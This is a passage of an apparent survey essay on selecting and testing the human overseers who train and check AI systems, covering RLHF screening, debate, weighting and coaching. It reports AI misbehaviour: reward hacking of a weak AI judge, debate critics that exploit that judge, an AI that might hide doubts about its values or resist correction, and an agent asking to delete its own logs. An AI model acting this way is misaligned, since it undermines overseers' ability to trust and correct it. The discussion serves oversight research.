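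They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For instance, an agent testing whether a model schemes against its developers might reveal the test by putting the word "scheming" in a file name the model can see. A reviewer's experience with careless colleagues may not prepare her for this. A selection test built from human mistakes would have the same gap.

Correlated errors make the problem worse. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be 20%. Agents that share training data and weights may well share assumptions, and so may the people who review them.

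Bowkis and colleagues accept that selecting and training judges would improve feedback, but consider these measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgment is limited. Geoffrey Irving, one of the co-authors, had hoped in 2019 that researchers could find or train "superjudges". The two positions are compatible, since a superjudge could be far better than other people and still miss the errors an AI makes after being trained on her approvals.

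The argument is not based on an experiment, though Wen and colleagues' results fit the second and third steps. It also doesn't show that many errors will remain after training. If training removes most errors, the rest can all be hard to see and still be few, as on the easier task in the earlier example. Bowkis and colleagues' conclusion depends on AI safety research being more like the harder task, where correct answers are rare before training but convincing wrong ones are not. That seems plausible for the most difficult questions and less so for routine ones.

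### Can the procedure favour the truth?

Optimists reply that a developer can train an AI system to help judges find errors they would miss alone. Even a simple version of this helped somewhat in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. People who saw an AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it were more accurate than others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

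Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the idea by training an AI model on maths problems with a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, a critic, trained to persuade the judge, also argued that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

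Without a critic, approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The sustained accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

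Kenton and colleagues also found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this. If a threshold exists, its position depends on the design of the debate as well as on the judge. A developer with mediocre overseers might gain more by adding a round of debate than by looking for better overseers.

In early runs of debate training, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think critics trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers could detect the exploitation because maths problems have right answers, but on a question about values, they might mistake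 a critic that won every time for a very good one.

The judge in these experiments was an AI model that never changed. A human judge might do worse, because she gets tired and her standards can drift as she works with the system. But she might also do better, because after reading several long critiques in a row she could begin to wonder why they were all so long.

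## How are overseers chosen now, and how could they be chosen better?

When developers hire people to rate their chatbots' replies, most of the screening they have described tests whether candidates agree with the developers' own staff. This is easier to check than whether candidates judge well. Researchers have proposed better tests, and ways to manage with overseers who are only fairly good.

### Screening at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

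OpenAI has published one of the fullest accounts of how it screened the contractors who helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, which supply freelance workers. OpenAI tested candidates in four ways.

1. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political content. The researchers checked how often these flags matched their own.
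2. Candidates ranked several replies to the same request, and the researchers compared the rankings with theirs.
3. Candidates wrote replies to sensitive requests, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 for the written replies. They treated these as loose cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively. Every test except the last question, which relied on candidates' own reports, measured how well a candidate matched or satisfied the researchers. These tests are suitable for choosing overseers who serve as what Coyne calls an extension of the designers, but they can't show whether a candidate would notice a false claim that the researchers had missed too.

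The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. This gives no sign that the screening made judgments more uniform. It doesn't show that the screening failed, though, because the two groups may have judged different material, and people can agree on a mistake.

Anthropic screened its overseers less strictly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), it hired most of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. At first, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations with the AI and kept the people who wrote well and raised varied, sophisticated topics. They guessed that these people would also be better at judging replies.

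The researchers didn't test this guess directly, but they later compared the overseers' choices with their own on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers called this poor compared with similar recent projects, including InstructGPT. The figure doesn't show who was wrong. If the researchers were always right, the overseers were right 63% of the time. But the two groups would also agree 63% of the time if each were right about 75.5% of the time and made mistakes independently (0.755² + 0.245²).

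Other evidence suggests that the overseers missed some simple mistakes. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The reward model trained on their choices also scored a confident, subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. The overseers may not be to blame for that error, because researchers wrote the wrong account and the reward model had learned only from replies written by AI.

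*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists two standard ways to screen overseers: agreement with one another and agreement with experts. Both would reject an overseer who noticed a flaw in something everyone else liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, warns about a related problem with evaluating a model using the same group of people whose ratings trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those people, but not that their ratings capture what matters.

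### What developers disclose now

Developers have since become much less open about whom they hire. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and found detailed accounts only in early documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes testing the people who wrote model answers on their reading, writing, understanding of the guidelines and agreement with the company's standards. It is unclear whether the people who compared replies took the same tests.

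Developers have published almost nothing about how workers were chosen for later models, up to Chalkidis's last update in September 2025. Anthropic's 2025 document on Claude 4 was among the more informative. It explains that outside companies engage and manage the workers who choose between outputs, but not how those companies select them. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about hiring, and those for Gemma and Qwen don't cover it. Outsiders therefore can't find out what the current tests are, how many people fail them, whether anyone retakes them, or whether high scorers judge better.

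Chalkidis suggests that competition explains some of this silence, but also that developers now rely more on AI feedback. In one version of this method, people write a list of principles and an AI system uses them to compare replies. The few people who write the principles then have the kind of influence that a large team of overseers used to share. The documents for half of the model families don't state who chose the objectives.

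Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as ones that screen job applicants, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies that build these systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust them, and override or stop them. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the Act sets no test of competence, and these duties don't cover the contractors who rate an AI model's replies while it is being trained.

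### Looking for superjudges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that researchers could look for "superjudges" by comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, known experts, or people who had more time to think.

Comparing candidates with people who had more time is the most promising test when nobody knows the right answer. A tester could have one group spend an hour on each reply, then look for people who reach the same verdicts in two minutes. Their quick approvals would resemble considered ones, which is close to what a developer wants. The test fails if the extra time mostly makes people surer of their first impression, as happened when participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues researched an AI's answers.

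Irving and Askell would like filters that developers can use without an independent source of truth. Researchers would still need one beforehand to check that the filter works. For instance, they could test a filter on legal questions that have agreed answers, then use it to pick judges for questions that don't. The main objection is that someone who judges legal arguments well might judge arguments about AI safety badly. Irving and Askell accept that expertise often fails to carry over to new subjects, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over better than knowledge of a subject does.

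They also list conditions for a good test question: the tester knows the answer, the wrong answer is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge can check some of the facts. Nothing irrelevant, such as a debater's tone of voice, should give the liar away.

Even a question that meets these conditions can mislead the tester. In an informal trial, two people debated a problem in theoretical computer science before a judge who didn't know the field. The judge believed the dishonest debater because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised she had misunderstood it. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next trial. A tester who had scored the first judge would have blamed her for a fault in the procedure, which hadn't let her ask questions.

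### Giving some overseers more weight

A developer doesn't have to either accept or reject a person. AISI's research agenda asks whether developers could improve training by giving less weight to an overseer's unsure answers, or to everything from an overseer who is poorly calibrated. When two answers are equally likely in advance and overseers make independent mistakes, the best weight for a person who is right with probability a is

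weight = ln(a / (1 − a)).

An overseer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. If one 90% overseer works with two 60% overseers, a simple majority vote is right 79% of the time. With these weights, the better overseer outvotes the other two together, so the group is right 90% of the time.

The same formula can use the confidence a person states for each answer, but only after the developer has corrected it. Without that correction, someone who is right 70% of the time when she claims to be 95% sure would get a weight of 2.9 instead of 0.8. Reducing a person's weight for poor calibration alone can backfire. It would penalise Omar, the overconfident overseer who could tell true claims from false ones, and favour Ruth, who was perfectly calibrated because she gave every claim a 50% chance.

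Weighting also requires several people to judge the same reply. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. AISI raises a similar trade-off with time, since overseers who think for longer produce fewer labels. If five people judge quickly, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which beats one slow verdict that is right 80% of the time. But if the quick judges are all swayed by flattery, the four extra verdicts add little, and the slow verdict is the better choice.

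On questions with a right answer, giving a person's judgments a low weight only reflects their record, but where people disagree about values, it takes away part of their say.

### Sending each reply to a person or an AI

A developer could also choose a judge for each reply. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a method they call hybridization. People and AI systems rate replies separately, and the developer uses whichever rating is more likely to be right, based for example on how confident each rater is.

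Suppose that half of the replies offer comfort and half contain computer code. People judge 80% of the comforting replies and 60% of the code correctly, while an AI rater judges 65% and 90% correctly. Overall, people would be right 70% of the time and the AI 77.5%, but sending each reply to the more accurate judge would raise accuracy to 85%. If the developer sends one reply in five to the less accurate judge, the figure drops to 80.5%. The benefit therefore depends on how well the developer can predict which judge will be more accurate, and the developer needs replies with known correct ratings to learn this.

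Bridgers and colleagues think people will always have to judge some replies, because on questions about human values people are by definition more accurate than AI. A reader objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. Bridgers replied that she meant an AI's action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it under the best conditions. She wasn't claiming that any group of people would state its values accurately under time pressure.

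She gives an example of better conditions, in which carefully selected and trained people discuss questions about how an AI should behave. The AI drafts a set of principles from their answers and shows what it would do in different situations. The participants criticise the draft, and the AI points out where their criticisms contradict what they said earlier.

The reader doubted that there was a single standard of accuracy to improve towards, because framing and even a reading list can change a person's conclusions. He preferred to look for an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. He also argued that such a committee wouldn't need to meet if an AI could predict what it would decide. But a developer would still have to compare some of the predictions with real meetings to know whether the predictions were accurate, and would have to choose who attended.

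### Allowing for a share of mistakes

Perhaps a developer can accept that overseers make mistakes and design the procedure to tolerate those mistakes. UK AISI proposes a form of debate that works if people are wrong on only a small share of questions, even if nobody knows which ones.

Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over whether a bridge design is safe. Alice says it is, and the debate breaks her case into many small questions for people to answer. The developer assumes that people get at most 1% of such questions wrong, so Bob may replace up to 1% of their answers with any he likes. If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on any small set of answers that people might have got wrong. To stop Bob changing his mind about which answers to replace, a frozen copy of him decides, and the developer samples questions to check that the copy doesn't replace too many answers.

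It is hard to specify which set of questions the 1% refers to. People might be right about 99% of a million ordinary questions, which leaves 10,000 they get wrong. A debate might ask only 200, and skilled debaters could steer towards strange questions that are all among those 10,000. The post acknowledges this problem. Counting only the questions that debates actually raise would avoid it, but the developer would still be assuming that people get few of those wrong.

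A reader of the post raised two more objections. If the limit applies to a very broad range of questions, Bob might be able to reject every answer relevant to the bridge, so Alice could lose even when she is right. The reader also asked how anyone could measure the share of mistakes on questions with no known answers.

One reply was that a developer can sometimes pay for more accurate answers, for instance from teams of experts with plenty of time, and see how often ordinary overseers differ from them. This gives a rough estimate of how often overseers make mistakes, but it misses any mistakes the experts share. Another reply was to raise the allowance for mistakes until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest allowance at which debates are still useful, which may be smaller than the share of mistakes people make.

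### Does an overseer need to be good at philosophy?

Some people in AI safety, including the researcher Wei Dai, think it matters whether the people in charge of very powerful AI systems can reason well about philosophy itself. They call this metaphilosophical competence. It includes the ability to tell a good philosophical argument from a merely persuasive one and to notice when a question is still open.

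In one thought experiment, a button makes one person vastly more intelligent and powerful than everyone else combined. She may mean well and still become convinced of a false ideology, with nobody able to make her reconsider. She may also do something irreversible before she has thought it through. Guesses about how many people would be safe to choose have ranged from fewer than 100 to more than 1% of everyone alive.

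Other researchers would require much less of an overseer. They think she mainly has to keep the AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people inspect it, correct it and switch it off. She doesn't need to know what a good future looks like if she can avoid irreversible decisions. People can then work on the philosophy at their own pace, with the AI's help.

The first group replies that a corrigible AI still carries out its overseer's bad ideas. Being cautious is also hard, because the overseer has to recognise which decisions are irreversible. If the AI asks her thousands of questions about what she wants, the questions could gradually change her values. She might never give an order that looks dangerous and still bring about an outcome she would once have rejected.

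Much of the dispute depends on whether AI systems will be good at philosophy. Scientists can run an experiment to discover that an AI's theory is wrong, but there is no similar check on a persuasive philosophical argument. Optimists point out that AI systems learn from human writing, which includes a lot of philosophy, and may develop roughly the same mix of abilities as people.

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* reports why four people in the field had not made this work a priority, and none of their explanations gives a reason to think that somebody has solved the problem. One expected the first advanced AI to help create digital copies of human minds, which could then answer the philosophical questions. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI systems philosophically competent and was confident it would work. A third kept the subject in mind while working on other things, and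 the fourth considered it important but felt better suited to a different problem.

The two goals may also conflict. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that an AI trained to be certain of its values might learn to suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on them, or might conclude that the certainty is unjustified and hide that conclusion. The post describes a similar conflict between corrigibility and philosophical competence. An AI that reasoned better than its overseers might well doubt that it should always accept their corrections.

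A developer choosing overseers today can test candidates for the more modest requirement. For example, if an AI agent asks to delete its own activity logs, there is a fairly clear right answer for anyone whose job is to keep it correctable. Philosophical competence has no comparable test, and a philosophy degree is a poor substitute, since wording and order influenced professional philosophers about as much as other academics. If very few people could safely hold enormous power, the developer should probably avoid giving that much to any one overseer.

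### A combined set of tests

No single test in the research so far would be enough, but a developer could combine several with different weaknesses. The last column of the table describes, for each test, a poor judge whom it would miss.

| Part of the test | What it measures | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering false replies mixed with equally warm true ones | Telling true from false, and knowing when she has | Someone who spots lies but doesn't mind them |
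| Reworded pairs, mixed with pairs that differ in substance | Responding to the facts of a case | Someone with an elaborate bad rule |
| The same replies some weeks later | Stable verdicts on clear cases | Someone with a lasting bias |
| A chain of small requests, then a comparison with the start | Resistance to gradual change | Someone who refuses all change |
| Replies from an AI trained to win approval | Judgment under pressure | Someone whose weak spot the AI hasn't found |
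| Irreversible requests, some of them justified | Keeping the AI correctable | Someone who is cautious but has cruel values |

The developer should set a minimum score for each part of the test rather than rely on the total. Otherwise a dogmatist who fails to notice false replies could still pass by being perfectly consistent. The minimums have to be fairly low, because a good judge will sometimes have a bad day.

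The test should resemble the job. AISI points out that a person who audits an AI agent may see a stream of actions that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one. If half of the test items are bad, the test won't measure whether an overseer can stay alert. But if only 1% are bad, she has to review 1,000 items to judge ten bad ones. A developer could collect this evidence over several months by hiding test items in her ordinary work.

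To find out whether the scores predict how well people do as overseers, the developer would also have to hire some people who failed, because otherwise it couldn't learn how they would have done. Everyone hired would do the same sandwiching tasks, on which specialists know the answers, and the developer would check whether the high scorers did better.

### Why most people who pass might be poor judges

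Even a fairly accurate test can select mostly poor judges if good ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10% of them are good judges. The test passes 80% of the good judges and fails 80% of the others. Then 80 of the 100 good judges pass, along with 180 of the 900 others. So only 80 of the 260 people who pass, or 31%, are good judges.

The result depends heavily on how common good judges are, which nobody knows.

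| Good judges among applicants | Among those who pass one test | Among those who pass two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

If 10% of the applicants are good judges, the test still triples the developer's chance of picking one. But if the developer chose 25 people at random from those who passed one test, the chance that most of them were good judges would be only about 2%. If the 25 were chosen from those who passed two independent tests, that chance would be over 90%.

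Two tests are rarely fully independent. If both use trick questions, for example, people who are good at trick questions will tend to pass both. Suppose half of the poor judges who pass the first test also pass the second, rather than the 20% expected if the tests were independent. Good judges would then make up 42% of those who pass both tests, down from 64% with independent tests.

Each extra test also rejects some good judges. If all six parts of the combined test were independent and each passed 80% of good judges, only 26% would pass all six. A developer can still find ten overseers this way to authorise dangerous actions, but probably can't find thousands of people to rate ordinary replies.

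The test is much better at identifying people to avoid. Of the 740 applicants who fail, only 20 (about 3%) are good judges. A developer could therefore use a short test to turn people away, then watch the rest at work before giving them more responsibility.

### Coaching

Once a test decides who gets a job, applicants will prepare for it. Suppose coaching raises the share of good judges who pass from 80% to 90%, and the share of poor judges who pass from 20% to 50%. Among the 1,000 applicants, 90 good judges and 450 poor judges would pass. Good judges would make up 17% of those who pass, down from 31%, even though the average score would have gone up.

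Some tests are easier to coach for than others. An applicant can learn the answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test in a minute, and can guess which answers an employer wants on a scale of open-minded thinking. She could pass a test of consistency by adopting a simple rule and following it every time, and a test of agreement with the developer by studying its guidelines. Knowing the guidelines is useful if her job is to apply them, but the developer would learn little about her own judgment from her score.

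Coaching is legitimate when applicants practise spotting flattering falsehoods and can then spot them in new material, because the developer gets better overseers. The developer can tell real improvement from familiarity with the test by using fresh items in an unfamiliar format, preferably hidden in ordinary work.

Applicants who take the test at home can paste the questions into a chatbot. The developer might then select people because their chatbot answered well, and later ask them to oversee a similar AI system. Supervised tests would prevent this but cost more. If overseers will have AI help on the job, the developer could allow it in the test and include questions on which the AI gives a convincing but wrong answer.

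Overseers keep learning what the developer rewards after they are hired. If a developer drops overseers who often disagree with its staff, the rest have a reason to predict the staff's opinion and suppress their own. Agreement would rise, and the developer might mistake this for better judgment. The developer could reduce this pressure by never dismissing anyone for disagreement alone, and by having someone check disputed verdicts without knowing who gave each one.

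### Whose values does the test select?

Screening can also change which values an AI system learns. Suppose that 60% of the public think a chatbot should always tell a grieving person the truth, and 40% think it may sometimes comfort them with a lie. The developer's staff agree with the majority and test whether applicants' answers match their own. If 80% of applicants who share the staff's view pass, but only 20% of those who don't, people with the majority view will hold 86% of the places on the panel. The staff didn't intend to exclude the minority; they failed applicants for giving answers that were wrong according to the key.

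Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors' preferences, the researchers' instructions and the requests sent by OpenAI's customers had all shaped the system. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of values. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35.

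Chalkidis found that later documents mostly stopped discussing such concerns. He argues that companies choose the objectives internally and that the result may serve their products better than society. He also cites Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans, while models without that training were closer to the views of people with low incomes and moderate politics. The selection of overseers may have caused this difference, but the developers' instructions could also have caused it.

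A defender of screening can reply that people who apply to rate chatbot replies for a living already differ from the public, so hiring them without a test wouldn't produce a representative group either. Representing the public also doesn't require accepting factual mistakes. If a rater approves a false medical claim because she believes it, her approval doesn't express a value, and most people who share her values would want her to know the truth.

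Testing overseers only on questions with factual answers would only partly solve this problem, because people with more education may do better on such questions and also hold different values. The developer could correct for this by taking the best scorers from each demographic group. Ouyang and colleagues couldn't hire by demographic group for legal reasons, so they asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify. Balancing a panel by age or income would also miss differences of opinion within each group.

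The same issue arises in deciding how much weight to give each overseer's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the preferences of overseers from that group might deserve more weight because they have more at stake, whatever their record of accuracy. AISI's proposal could give the same people's judgments less weight if their confidence was poorly calibrated. A developer has to decide which principle applies before choosing a formula, and accuracy scores can't settle that decision because it is about fairness.

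A developer could instead split the two jobs, with a representative panel deciding what the chatbot should aim for and tested overseers judging whether its replies meet that aim. Chalkidis describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) that tried the first half of this. About 1,000 American adults helped write principles for an AI system, and the researchers compared the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on many measures and was more willing to engage with contentious topics.

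The tested overseers would still have some power over values, because general principles leave room for interpretation. A panel might agree that a chatbot should be both honest and kind, but leave the overseers to decide what that means for the man whose dog died. The developer could send such cases back to the panel, along with a random sample of the overseers' other verdicts, so that the panel can see how the overseers have applied its principles.
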